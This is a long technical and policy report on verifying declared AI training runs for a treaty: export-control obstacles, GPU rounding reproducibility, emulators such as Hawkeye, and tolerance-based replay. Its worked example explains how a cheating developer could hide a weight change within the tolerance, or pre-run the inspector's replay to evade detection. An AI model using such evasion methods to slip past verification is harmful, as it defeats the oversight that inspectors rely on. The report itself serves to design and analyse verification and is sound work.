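The location matters because the new rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The only exemption is for companies whose ultimate headquarters is in the United States, and an international body could hardly qualify. Exports to several other groups of countries need licenses too, which rules out many places that China might regard as neutral. Switzerland and Norway are not among the five countries or in any of the other groups.

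A host government could also put its whole supply of AI chips at risk if it let a replay facility open without a clear ruling from Washington. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that it may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements on chips.

If the facility belongs to an international body headquartered in Geneva, the license requirement depends on whether the facility provides computing power "to or for" a Chinese organization. Letting a Chinese inspector log in and run programs would plainly count if the cluster were large enough. The answer is less clear if the body's own staff run the replay and send China only a pass or fail. China has not used the machines in any ordinary sense, and it can't train a model with a one-bit answer, but the facility did the calculation at China's request, and BIS included "indirect" access in the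 rule.

The same doubt arises in reverse when an American or international inspector checks a Chinese developer. The facility then repeats part of the developer's training, which looks like computing "for" a Chinese company, even though the company already has the resulting weights. BIS says the rule exists because Chinese companies might train or run advanced models useful to armies and spies. A replay gives the company nothing new, so BIS would have good reason to approve it, but a cautious operator would want that approval in writing.

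A data center that begins providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive needs a license at that point. Companies that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19 to get one. The rule covers foreign-made equipment that contains American chips, including servers built in Europe, however small the chips' share of its value. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has also kept a rule that extends its control worldwide to many chips made abroad with American technology.

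Nvidia might add demands. On November 30 it said that companies that resell computing power would have to use a special tool to verify who is using its advanced chips and where, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. A treaty body wouldn't sell computing power, so it might be exempt. If it weren't, the tool could be hard to use in Cankaya's design, which cuts every cluster off from outside networks.

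The November rule removes a potential obstacle for an American developer taking a checkpoint to a facility in Geneva. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category that BIS had created for controlling model weights but never enforced. BIS will also judge license applications under the new data-center requirement case by case, so a treaty facility could ask for a single license that covers its equipment and users. But BIS could change the terms later. It has reversed direction several times since 2022, and a facility that could no longer get spare parts would gradually lose the ability to replay anything.

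### American limits on using Huawei's chips

The US government may object if an American inspector uses Ascend chips to replay a run from an Ascend cluster. In May 2025, BIS published guidance on advanced chips designed by Chinese companies, saying that manufacturers had probably used American software, technology or equipment to make them without the licenses that American law requires. BIS named three Huawei models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

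The guidance relies on General Prohibition Ten, a long-standing export rule that forbids people to buy, store, use, transport or service a covered item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon softened this to a warning about the risks of using them but kept the legal argument.

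That argument concerns the chip's history, so the user's nationality makes no difference in principle. It applies to a Swiss technician running an Ascend cluster in Geneva as well as to an American one. In practice, American staff, American suppliers and anyone with a bank account in the United States face more risk, because Washington can punish them more easily. BIS told buyers to ask their suppliers whether the necessary licenses existed. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019 and would have trouble producing them.

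BIS said, however, that it did not intend to act against people who obtain one of these chips solely to analyze or evaluate its technical capabilities, for example by destructive testing. An American laboratory could probably rely on this allowance to take an Ascend chip apart and measure what it can do. The allowance would be a poor basis for running a few hundred of the chips for years to check treaty declarations, which is a different activity from evaluating a chip.

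An inspector working for the US government would still need permission, but from its own government. BIS could authorize the use of Ascend chips at a named facility, or withdraw the guidance for treaty work. The guidance names models from before Huawei's Ascend 950 series, but its reasoning would presumably cover the newer chips too. It was aimed at high-performance Chinese chips, and industry analysts told the Associated Press that the 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures.

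In response, China's Commerce Ministry warned in May 2025 that any organization or person who carried out the American measures against Ascend might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A neutral facility could therefore risk American penalties if it used Ascend chips, and Chinese penalties if it refused them and cited the American guidance. It would need assurances from both governments before buying any.

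### Chinese limits on foreign and domestic chips

China's government has also made it harder to import the chips that the United States is willing to sell. It has urged companies to use domestic chips, and Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing had not cleared a Hong Kong shipment of about 600,000 H200s for import. A Chinese inspector building a 256-chip replay cluster would need only about one in every 2,300 of those chips, but would still have to ask for an exception to national policy.

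It would probably need a second exception to install them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and a replay facility run by a Chinese ministry would be one of those data centers. Chinese officials have also questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, so the facility's security staff might object too.

It is less clear whether China would let its own accelerators leave. Beijing is not known to ban exports of Ascend chips, and Huawei has offered them to customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The domestic shortage has probably limited such sales more than any law. But China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government require licenses for goods with military uses and temporarily control items not yet on its list. After the United States announced the November rule, the Chinese Commerce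 Ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Such a dispute could affect an inspector who depended on either Huawei or Nvidia for spare parts.

### The exception for nuclear and chemical inspectors

American export rules already contain license exceptions for three international inspecting bodies. A *license exception* is a standing permission to export certain goods, under stated conditions, without applying for a license each time. These exceptions are in Section 740.11, which eCFR publishes as *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Two of the bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its European counterpart, Euratom, check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The third is the Organisation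 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

An American company can ship equipment or software for official safeguards work to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna or its offices in Toronto and Tokyo. The IAEA can then send the equipment on to any country, as long as it keeps control of the equipment and brings it back when it is obsolete or no longer needed. A similar exception for the OPCW also covers technical knowledge, including controlled information an inspector learns by looking at American equipment or talking with the people who run it.

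A replay facility would fit the basic arrangement quite well. It would stay in one place under constant guard, so the treaty body could easily show that it controlled the chips. The duty to return old equipment would be harder to apply, because the inspected party won't want chips that have held its model weights to leave the facility. But the section also lets the IAEA destroy equipment that has left safeguards use, and an AI treaty could make destruction the normal procedure.

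A new AI inspection body couldn't use these exceptions as they stand, because they apply only to the organizations they name. Another part of the section covers cooperating governments and the civil organizations they form, provided every member is a cooperating government. This requirement excludes the United Nations and would exclude any treaty body with China as a member.

If the US government took part in the inspections itself, it could use a further provision that covers exports in support of an American program with a foreign government or an international organization. The agreement for the program must already be in force, the exporter must have a contract with a US agency, and the head of the responsible agency or a delegate must authorize the shipment in writing, naming the goods and the people who will receive them. That might be enough for an American-supplied cluster in a jointly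 run facility, but the treaty body would depend on a US agency for every delivery, and a Chinese inspector might reasonably object to that.

#### What an AI version would need

The simplest change would be to add the new body to section 740.11 by name. The new paragraph would have to cover technology as well as equipment, as the OPCW's does, because inspectors looking for tampering would want to see design files and talk to engineers. It would also have to cover equipment that the United States controls for its encryption. The nuclear exception leaves out some of this equipment, and AI servers can fall into the same category.

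Adding the name would not be enough. BIS's *License Exceptions* explains that an exception lifts license requirements arising under General Prohibitions One, Two, Three and Eight of the export rules. The November data-center rule controls the chips' end use, which falls under Prohibition Five, and the guidance on Ascend falls under Ten. So unless BIS also wrote an exemption into the data-center rule, a large facility serving China might still need a license for its Nvidia chips. It would need a separate authorization to run Ascend. The rules on exceptions also contain general limits, some specific to advanced chips, and BIS would have to check the new paragraph against them.

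The new body would also need a policy on staff. Under the nuclear and chemical exceptions, people from countries that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism may not use certain enhanced computers without BIS's approval. China isn't on that list, but a treaty with many members might include a country that is. Inspectors from that country could be unable to use those computers unless BIS approved.

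BIS could make all these changes quickly if the government wanted them. The January and November rules both took effect the day they were published, without prior public comment. China would have to make matching changes to its limits on importing foreign chips and give some assurance about exporting Huawei's. If Washington acted alone, the facility could replay Nvidia runs for both sides but might never receive the Ascend machines it needed for the rest.

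### Computers for North Korea and Iran

An international body might decide that national export rules don't bind it and ignore them. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency that administers patent treaties, tried something similar. WIPO gives technical help to national patent offices. In 2012 Fox News reported that it had supplied computers and related equipment to North Korea's patent office, and it soon emerged that WIPO had also sent equipment to Iran.

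WIPO bought ordinary office technology for North Korea through a supplier in China, and an American bank blocked its payment because of US sanctions. Some of the machines were American brands. An American company would have needed a license to send the equipment, but WIPO's lawyers thought American domestic law didn't bind an international organization.

The UN's sanctions officials later found no breach of the Security Council's restrictions, but members of the US Congress still opened an investigation. WIPO brought in two outside reviewers, Stig Edqvist and John Barker. In a September 2012 report, they criticized the agency for delivering equipment that many of its member states could not legally have sent themselves. WIPO stopped supplying computer hardware under the program.

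Unlike the IAEA and the OPCW, which have the exceptions in section 740.11, WIPO had no special permission in American law for this work. Even if WIPO's lawyers were right about its legal immunity, that immunity did not cover the bank that handled the payment. A replay facility would rely on outside companies far more than WIPO, which needed only a few deliveries of office computers. The facility's advanced AI chips would need replacement parts and software support for as long as the treaty lasted, and any supplier that feared an American penalty could refuse to provide them.

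## Experiments on matching and imitating a chip's rounding

An inspector with the same chips can still fail to reproduce an honest training run, because software and settings, as well as the chip's circuits, affect how numbers are added and rounded. Researchers have measured which of these details matter, mostly on Nvidia GPUs and with finished models, which are easier to rerun than a training job. Some have also written programs that imitate one chip's rounding on another machine, so inspectors might not need the original chip.

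### What has to match

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on rented Nvidia GPUs with ordinary software and measured how much the results differed. When two runs used the same GPU model, software and settings, the difference was exactly zero. This held for separate cards of the same model from different cloud companies, so small manufacturing variations had no effect.

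Cankaya also gave seven GPU models the same 1,134-token text. The H100 and the H200 produced identical results, so an inspector with H200s might be able to replay a run from H100s. The A100's and A40's results differed, although both GPUs belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation. The distance between their results was 0.50, nearly as large as the 0.53 between the A100 and the much newer H100.

The software matters because it contains the *kernels*, the routines that each run one operation on the chip. Nvidia's cuBLAS library has many kernels for matrix multiplication and picks one based on the shape of the matrices. On the A100, Cankaya found no change between versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, but intermediate results changed by 1 to 5 percent between versions 11.8 and 12.1.

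The driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU, translates some programs from an intermediate form into machine code. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a driver update can therefore change the results of an unchanged program.

A replay facility also has to reproduce the math library's errors. Yang and colleagues found that cuBLAS sometimes leaves out the last terms of a long sum. When they multiplied matrices of ones on Nvidia's GB300, one version of the library returned 8,640 instead of 8,648. An older version got that sum right but returned 57,600 instead of 57,608 for a longer one. PyTorch's standard matrix multiplication command doesn't use the faulty kernel, but custom training code might.

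Batch size can change the results because it changes the shape of the matrices. Cankaya kept one request to a model the same and varied how many others the GPU processed alongside it. The answer to that request usually changed slightly, though the content of the other requests made no difference. The effect weakened as texts got longer, and batch size stopped mattering when the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. A small replay facility that put more training examples on each chip than the original cluster did could get different results for the same reason.

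Dividing work among chips can change the results only if it splits a sum. Cankaya got identical results with one, two and four GPUs when each GPU handled whole layers of a model and passed its output to the next. Developers also use *tensor parallelism*, which splits a single matrix multiplication among several GPUs and then adds up their partial results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) traces differences between runs to this practice. Its remedy is to add in the same order for any number of GPUs. A facility with 256 chips could in principle use a similar method to replay part of a 20,000-chip run. Each chip would do the work of about 80 of the original chips, one after another, and the software would combine the partial results in the original order.

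Random numbers can differ even between hardware generations, so Beam's developers set the starting weights on an ordinary processor when they compared machines, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Keeping records does not help if a kernel adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya found one such kernel, used with some compressed models, that gave different answers on repeated runs on the same GPU. Such kernels are more common in training. *DASH* (2026) reports that forcing a fixed order in one part of training, the backward pass through a model's attention layers, can cut throughput by up to 37.9 percent. Better scheduling recovered some of the lost throughput, making this step up to 1.28 times faster. Developers already accept such slowdowns to make their runs easier to debug, and *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in the industry.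 According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

| What has to match | What happens if it changes | Can a facility record and copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Results differ unless the two models share the same arithmetic | The facility must buy the chip or imitate it |
| Library and driver versions | Some updates change nothing, others change many results | Yes, if it keeps the old software and machines that can run it |
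| Kernel for each operation | The order of addition and the rounding change | Yes, from the code and versions, or from a log of the kernels |
| Batch size on each chip | The library may pick another kernel | Yes, with one number per step |
| Division of work among chips | Results differ if it splits a sum | Yes, but a smaller facility needs software that keeps the original order |
| Random numbers | The two runs diverge at once | Yes, if both sides use a common generator or save the numbers |
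| Order in which partial results arrive | Even the same machine gives different answers | No; the developer has to avoid such kernels during training |

An inspector who buys the right GPUs and installs this year's software has matched only the first row. The developer has to supply most of the other information, and some of it will be lost unless the developer saves it during training.

### Following another GPU with a rounding log

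Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) made an early attempt at exact replay across chips, in which the developer also had to save its rounding decisions. Their paper, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, considers a customer who pays a company to train a model and later asks an auditor to repeat the training on a different GPU.

In this method, both GPUs calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Their results normally differ only in the last few digits of the 64-bit number, so rounding usually removes the difference. The difference remains when the two results are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose the shorter format held only whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU got 2.4999 and the auditor's got 2.5001, the first would round to 2 and the second to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "down"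 in a log, and the auditor uses the log to round down to 2 as well.

The auditor can't copy every decision, though. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and the auditor gets 3.0001, both numbers round to 3. The trainer rounded up to reach 3, but an auditor who also rounded up would get 4. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" for any result that isn't close to a boundary.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti, using each as both trainer and auditor. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. For every pair of GPUs, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly. Without the log, the weights diverged, even when both sides calculated in 64 bits and rounded.

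The log took up about 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2, after compression. At that rate, the 100 passes through the data that ResNet-50 needed would produce about 7.5 terabytes of logs, though the model's weights fit in 92 megabytes. The auditor used the log to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

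A dishonest trainer who knew the auditor's GPU could also manipulate the log. With 20 results near a boundary, there are about a million combinations of rounding decisions, and the trainer could pick the one that produced the model it preferred. Srivastava and colleagues argued that this wouldn't be enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since the trainer would still have to use the agreed data and settings, but they left a full analysis to later work. They also didn't cover training spread over many chips. Large developers would also object to the use of 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process many times more slowly than the 16-bit and 8-bit formats developers normally use.

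### How Hawkeye works out a GPU's arithmetic

Two of the same researchers worked on a later project, *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), which does not change the original calculation. The team worked out how Nvidia's GPUs round and wrote software that rounds the same way on an ordinary processor. Training runs at full speed, and the trainer keeps no rounding log.

Nvidia's GPUs do most of their matrix multiplication in *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply two small blocks of numbers in one instruction. In Hawkeye the blocks are 16 by 16, so each number in the result is a running total plus 16 new products. Nvidia's programming manual describes the order of addition and the rounding as "unspecified", according to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025). Badash and colleagues had to infer both by feeding the GPU carefully chosen numbers:

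1. They checked whether the GPU rounds each product before adding it. They multiplied 2,047 by 2,047, whose product has more digits than the 16-bit format can hold, and got exactly 4,190,209. The GPU therefore keeps the full product.
2. They looked for the order of addition. They chose a group of terms, filled it with large positive and negative numbers that cancel out, and made every other term tiny. If the GPU adds up that group separately, the large numbers cancel before they meet the tiny ones, and the tiny ones survive. Otherwise the large numbers swallow some of them. They tried every possible group.
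3. They measured how many digits the GPU keeps while adding. They added 1, −1 and a small number, then made the small number smaller until it disappeared from the answer.
4. They tested the rounding with numbers that lay partly beyond the last digit. The GPU simply cut off the extra digits and did not round to the nearest value.
5. They checked at which point the GPU puts its results back into standard form, and how it handles numbers that are extremely close to zero or too large for the format.
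6. They put these rules into a simulator and compared its results with the GPU's.

The tests showed that two generations of Nvidia's chips add numbers differently. Ampere GPUs add the running total and the first eight of 16 products, round, and then add the other eight. Hopper GPUs add the running total and all 16 products at once. Ampere keeps 24 binary digits during the addition and Hopper keeps 25.

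Badash and colleagues used their Hawkeye code to reproduce 100,000 random 16-by-16 matrix multiplications from Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace GPUs, using two 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format. Every result matched the GPU's to the last bit. Reproducing a 4,096-by-4,096 multiplication took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, a processor for personal computers. An H200 running at its rated speed could do the same multiplication in about 0.14 milliseconds, roughly 350,000 times faster. That slowdown is about 35 times the 10,000-fold figure that an expert suggested to Baker and colleagues, but Badash and colleagues had not optimized their code.

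Hawkeye covers matrix multiplication but not attention or complete models. Badash and colleagues say that an auditor needs to know only which GPU did the calculation. That was true in their tests because they had written the GPU kernels themselves and knew the order in which the kernels processed the blocks. In a real training run, that order often depends on a closed-source library.

### Rebuilding the library and the rest of the calculation

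Yang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Meta worked out the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers. They placed 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny number in a long row of zeros, so the correct sum was the tiny number. If all three fall in the same part of the sum and the tiny number comes first, adding 1,024 rounds it away and the answer is zero. If the large pair falls in a later part, it cancels out there and the answer is the tiny number.

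They then moved the pair along the row one place at a time. In a sum of 576 terms on a GB300, the answer stayed at zero until the pair reached position 192 (counting from zero), where the tiny number appeared. The tiny number vanished again only at position 383, where the pair straddled another boundary. The library had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192 terms each.

They built a table of how cuBLAS adds for every kind of matrix it handles, using tests like this one and checking which kernels the library launched. They used the table to write their own multiplication kernels and compared these with cuBLAS on 110,813 random matrix shapes on a GB300. All but 60 matched exactly, and those 60 differed because of the error in cuBLAS that drops the end of a sum. On the GB200 and the H100, the results also matched exactly wherever cuBLAS computed the full sum. On larger multiplications,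 the new kernels ran at 56 to 93 percent of the speed of cuBLAS. Kernels that combined a multiplication with the operation that followed it were often faster than running the two separately with cuBLAS.

Yang and colleagues also changed a compiler, the program that turns a developer's code into instructions for the chip, so that it could enforce an order of addition. The compiled code adds neighboring numbers in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, regardless of how many parts of the chip share the work. In their tests, 19 of 27 kernels came within 10 percent of their speed without an enforced order. If a developer used such a compiler from the start, an inspector wouldn't have to work out the order afterwards.

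They also built a program that compares two compiled Nvidia kernels without running them, and a similar program for AMD kernels. In tests on 51,152 compiled versions of Nvidia kernels, the Nvidia program never labeled two kernels equivalent when their results differed. An inspector could use it to check that a substitute kernel will give the same results as the one the developer declared.

Yang and colleagues ran all these experiments on the same GPUs as cuBLAS, the library they were copying, so the real tensor cores did the innermost additions. An inspector who wanted to replay a run on a different chip would need both their method for imitating cuBLAS and Hawkeye's method for imitating the chip.

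#### Imitating a complete model

Cankaya combined the two in an emulator for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The emulator runs entirely on ordinary processors and imitates the A100, L40, L40S and H100.

Besides the tensor cores and the kernels, the emulator has to reproduce the special circuits that GPUs use for functions such as exponentials and square roots. Their results can differ slightly from the correctly rounded value, and the difference depends on the chip. Nvidia publishes only how large the errors can be, which isn't enough to predict the exact bits. Cankaya therefore ran some functions on every possible 32-bit input and saved the results, which took up about 4 gigabytes for one function. *SFU-Sim* (2026) replaces such tables with a model of the circuits, which produced no mismatches in tests against real GPUs.

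Cankaya's emulator matched all roughly 71 million intermediate numbers compared in one attention layer. On the A100, it also matched runs through the entire model with texts of 32 and 250 tokens. It failed on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens. cuBLAS had switched to a kernel that Cankaya hadn't modeled, so 37.9 percent of the numbers from one operation were wrong. That kernel belongs to the nvjet family, which Yang and colleagues also encountered in their later work on cuBLAS, so this gap can probably be closed.

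Cankaya estimated that tens to hundreds of server processors could continuously check a random sample of a large company's inference. Checking training would take much more computation. For example, a single update that processes 10 million tokens, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. With Cankaya's figures for a large server processor, and a tenfold slowdown for imitating the GPU, 1,000 processors would need about an hour for one such update and more than eight months to replay 60 segments of 100 updates each. An inspector would have to check shorter segments or run the emulator on accelerators. Badash and colleagues suggest using accelerators as a next step for Hawkeye.

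### Does the facility need identical chips?

Cankaya's system overview for rival states says that a replay doesn't need identical hardware, only the information required to reproduce the order of addition. The emulator supports the claim that identical hardware is unnecessary for inference on four Nvidia GPUs. But to make the emulator work, Cankaya had to model much more than the order of addition, including the number of digits inside the tensor cores and the special circuits. In one place the compiler had fused a multiplication with an addition, and the emulator had to do the same.

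These details partly support the opposite view. Yang and colleagues point out that developers assemble their systems from parts built by different teams, and that a single part that adds numbers differently is enough to break the match. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that auditors of companies that run models for customers will still need statistical checks that allow for small differences, because these companies use a variety of software, custom kernels and GPU types.

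Under a treaty, the inspected party would have more reason to keep its system fixed and documented than a company serving customers does. A training run can still last for months, and engineers may update drivers or move to another cluster during that time, so they would have to record the hardware and software used for each segment. Because each replay starts from a saved checkpoint, an error in one segment's record wouldn't affect the replays of other segments. If a record listed the wrong driver version, the inspector could repeat that segment with the right one. An exact match across billions of weights would then be very unlikely to happen by chance.

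Exact replay also reveals any change that affects the rounding, including changes that a looser comparison would miss. Cankaya tried to detect wrongly declared settings by replaying results from one GPU model on another. A different method of computing attention produced a difference 5 to 10 times as large as the normal gap between the chips, but a false batch size or a different division of work among GPUs did not stand out at all.

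So the facility doesn't need identical chips if somebody has already built and tested an emulator for the chip and all the software in question. Until then, matched hardware is the safer choice. With it, the facility doesn't have to copy the most difficult item in the table, though it still has to copy the others.

### Chips and training runs that the experiments leave out

None of these experiments covers Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, or any Chinese accelerator, including Huawei's Ascend. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, built software models of three generations of AMD's matrix units and matched them against the hardware on 10 million random inputs. They could not include the fourth generation because they had no access to one of the chips.

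The same kind of test may be possible on Huawei's Ascend chips. *NeutronSparse* (2026) describes Ascend's main matrix unit as multiplying 16-by-16 blocks of 16-bit numbers, the same size that Hawkeye uses. But Huawei changed how this unit exchanges data with the rest of the chip in later Ascend designs, so software written for one design may round intermediate results at different points on another. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) combines several 16-bit multiplications to get a more accurate answer on the older Ascend 910A, which has no matrix unit for 32-bit numbers. It doesn't predict the exact bits that the chip produces.

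The emulators also don't cover a full training step. Cankaya's handles only the forward pass, in which a model computes its output. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, followed by a sum of those changes over all the chips and the optimizer's update. Many of the kernels that add numbers in order of arrival are in the backward pass. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced whole training runs on different GPUs, but with small models and without spreading the work over many chips. The fixed arithmetic that Donaghy and colleagues used for Open-1B covers every training step, but it limited their chips to about 5 percent of their rated speed.

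The effect of scale is also unknown. Yang and colleagues tested individual kernels and lacked the resources to measure how well their method works across different machines or in a training job. A run on 20,000 chips adds a network, software that coordinates the chips, and regular equipment failures, any of which could change how the cluster combines its sums.

### One sample chip, or the maker's help?

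The experiments on Nvidia and AMD chips suggest that an inspector can build an emulator without the chipmaker's help. Researchers used chips that anyone could buy or rent, and Cankaya used GPUs from ordinary cloud services. One working sample of each chip model may be enough, since separate cards gave identical results. But the inspector needs to run calculations of their choice on the sample, so a chip that someone else has locked inside a finished product would be of little use.

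A single Ascend chip might be much easier for an American inspector to obtain than a whole cluster, because measuring how the chip rounds would probably fall under the US allowance for evaluating such chips. The inspector could then run an emulator of that rounding on trusted hardware.

But testing a sample can't prove that the emulator is always right. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, calculated that even a short sum of 8-bit products has about 10^77 possible inputs. They modeled 11 Nvidia GPUs using targeted tests like Hawkeye's, then compared each model with the real chip on 10 million random inputs. The random inputs exposed features that nobody had known to test for. An expert had to study each mismatch and revise the model, and Khattak and Mikaitis say that fully automating this is still an open problem. *Generalized Methodology for Determining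 Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) offers tests that work on different GPU designs, which should shorten the work for each new generation.

A rare error in the emulator would cause a mismatch even in an honest run, so the inspector would want to keep the sample chip and repeat any failed calculation on it. The chipmaker could make such errors less likely by explaining how the chip adds and sharing its libraries' source code, but Nvidia and Huawei may refuse to share these with a foreign inspector. The developer could instead train with kernels whose code the inspector can read, as DeepSeek did in part when it replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library for V4. The inspector would then need to work out only the chip's own arithmetic.

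## Replay on a different chip with an agreed margin of error

An inspector who has neither the right chip nor a tested emulator of it can still rerun the training on other hardware and allow for a small difference. As before, a segment of k updates passes if the declared and replayed weights are close enough:

‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

When the replay runs on a different accelerator family, the tolerance ε has to cover the rounding differences between honest runs, so a cheating party can hide a change of roughly the same size. How serious this is depends on how far apart honest runs on the two families are, and few measurements of this have been published for training.

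### Setting the tolerance from honest runs

To choose ε, the parties need some segments that both sides accept as honest. They run each one on both families, starting from the same checkpoint with the same data, and record the distance between the two results. They then set ε somewhat above these distances. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) used a rule like this to check matrix multiplications on GPUs, with a tolerance of three times the largest error measured in correct results.

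The right tolerance for one model may be wrong for another. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021), the paper behind Shavit's procedure, points out that the tolerance depends on the model, the data, the training settings and the number of updates between checkpoints, as well as the hardware. So the parties can't simply calibrate on a small public model. The best calibration would use the inspected party's own model on its own chips while inspectors watch. But an inspector who had a few trusted Ascend chips for this could also use them for a matched replay, if only a slow one. Calibration is most useful to an inspector who can use the other chip family for a week or two but can't keep a cluster of those chips.

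The tolerance ε also has an upper limit. Jia and colleagues wanted it to be far smaller than the distance between two independently trained models, because otherwise the test would accept an unrelated model. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that accepting any given share of honest updates requires a minimum tolerance. There is also a maximum tolerance that keeps forgeries below a chosen rate. If rounding noise pushes the minimum above the maximum, no value of ε achieves both.

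### How the differences build up

How fast two honest runs drift apart depends on how the rounding differences from successive updates combine. If each update adds a difference of size 0.1 and these differences point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the runs are about 0.1 × √k apart after k updates, or 1.0 after 100. If they all point the same way, the distance after 100 updates is 10. Training can also magnify existing differences. If each update magnifies them by 1 percent, an early difference is 2.7 times as large after 100 updates and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

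Jia and colleagues measured this growth with ResNet-20, a small image classifier that they trained for about 78,000 updates. They expressed the error as a share of the distance between independently trained models. The error was about 0.001 when they repeated a single update and 0.955 when they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights, data order and settings, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Switching on the software's deterministic mode reduced the error to 0.569, but it made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

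Shorter segments give the differences less time to grow. In the example where they partly cancel, cutting a segment from 100 updates to 25 halves the distance to 0.5, so the inspector can halve ε as well. But the inspected party then has to supply four times as many checkpoints, which raises storage from 20 petabytes to 80 for a run of a million updates with 2-terabyte checkpoints.

A developer whose own chips are deterministic could avoid most of that storage. It could record a hash of the weights every 25 updates, save the full checkpoint only every 1,000, and recompute the ones in between when the inspector asks for them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests something similar, in which the inspected party retrains a chosen segment and saves extra checkpoints as it does so. The developer would have to record the hashes first, though,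 because without them a cheating party could invent the extra checkpoints afterwards and spread one large discrepancy over many short steps, each within the tolerance.

### A worked example

Suppose that honest runs on two chip families end up 1.0 apart on average after one segment, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the parties set ε at 1.4. A cheating party trains as declared but also makes a secret change of size t to the weights. In a model with a billion weights, two unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the change and the rounding noise add up like the two short sides of a right triangle:

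√(1² + t²) < 1.4, so t < √0.96 ≈ 0.98

The party can hide a change nearly as large as the noise. Smaller changes barely affect the distance. A change of 0.3, for example, raises it from 1.0 to 1.04, an increase of less than half a standard deviation.

A tighter tolerance leaves less room but causes more false alarms. If the honest distances follow a bell curve and the inspector replays 60 segments, the figures are:

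| ε | Chance that one honest segment fails | Chance of a false alarm in 60 replays | Largest change that passes with average noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3% | 75% | 0.66 |
| 1.3 | 0.13% | 8% | 0.83 |
| 1.4 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 0.98 |

With ε at 1.2, three out of four honest parties would face an investigation in every round. Raising ε to 1.4 almost eliminates false alarms and makes the hidden change only 50% larger, so an inspector would probably accept the looser value.

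If a party can't predict the noise, a segment with a change of 0.98 will fail about half the time, whenever the noise is above average. With a change of 0.72, it would pass about 98 percent of the time. But a party that owns the same kind of chip as the inspector can run the replay itself before it commits to the checkpoint. It then knows exactly what result the inspector will get and can declare any weights within 1.4 of it.

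#### "It was only noise"

Suppose a segment comes out at 1.5, and the inspected party says this part of the training was unusually sensitive to rounding. Repeating the replay won't show whether that is true, because deterministic machines will return 1.5 again.

Replaying the segment on a third chip family could help. Suppose the declared run used Ascend chips, the inspector replays the segment on both Nvidia and AMD machines, and the weights from any two of these families normally end up 1.0 apart. If the two replays are 1.0 apart but the declared weights are 1.5 from each of them, that is strong evidence against the party, unless Ascend's arithmetic is noisier in that part of the training. To rule this out, the inspector would have to watch the segment run on real Ascend chips.

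Some excuses for a mismatch, such as heat, are easier to test. Alpay and Başaran ran an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load until it reached 80°C and also tested it under sudden swings in power. Across 139,264 checks of matrix products, the rounding error stayed the same and the card made no mistakes. A party that blamed a mismatch on a hot data center would therefore need evidence beyond the temperature.

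### Measurements on different chips

In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same language model, with 8 billion weights, on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210, a GPU of a similar generation. Fewer than one in ten of the model's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next word, were identical to the last bit on the two chips.

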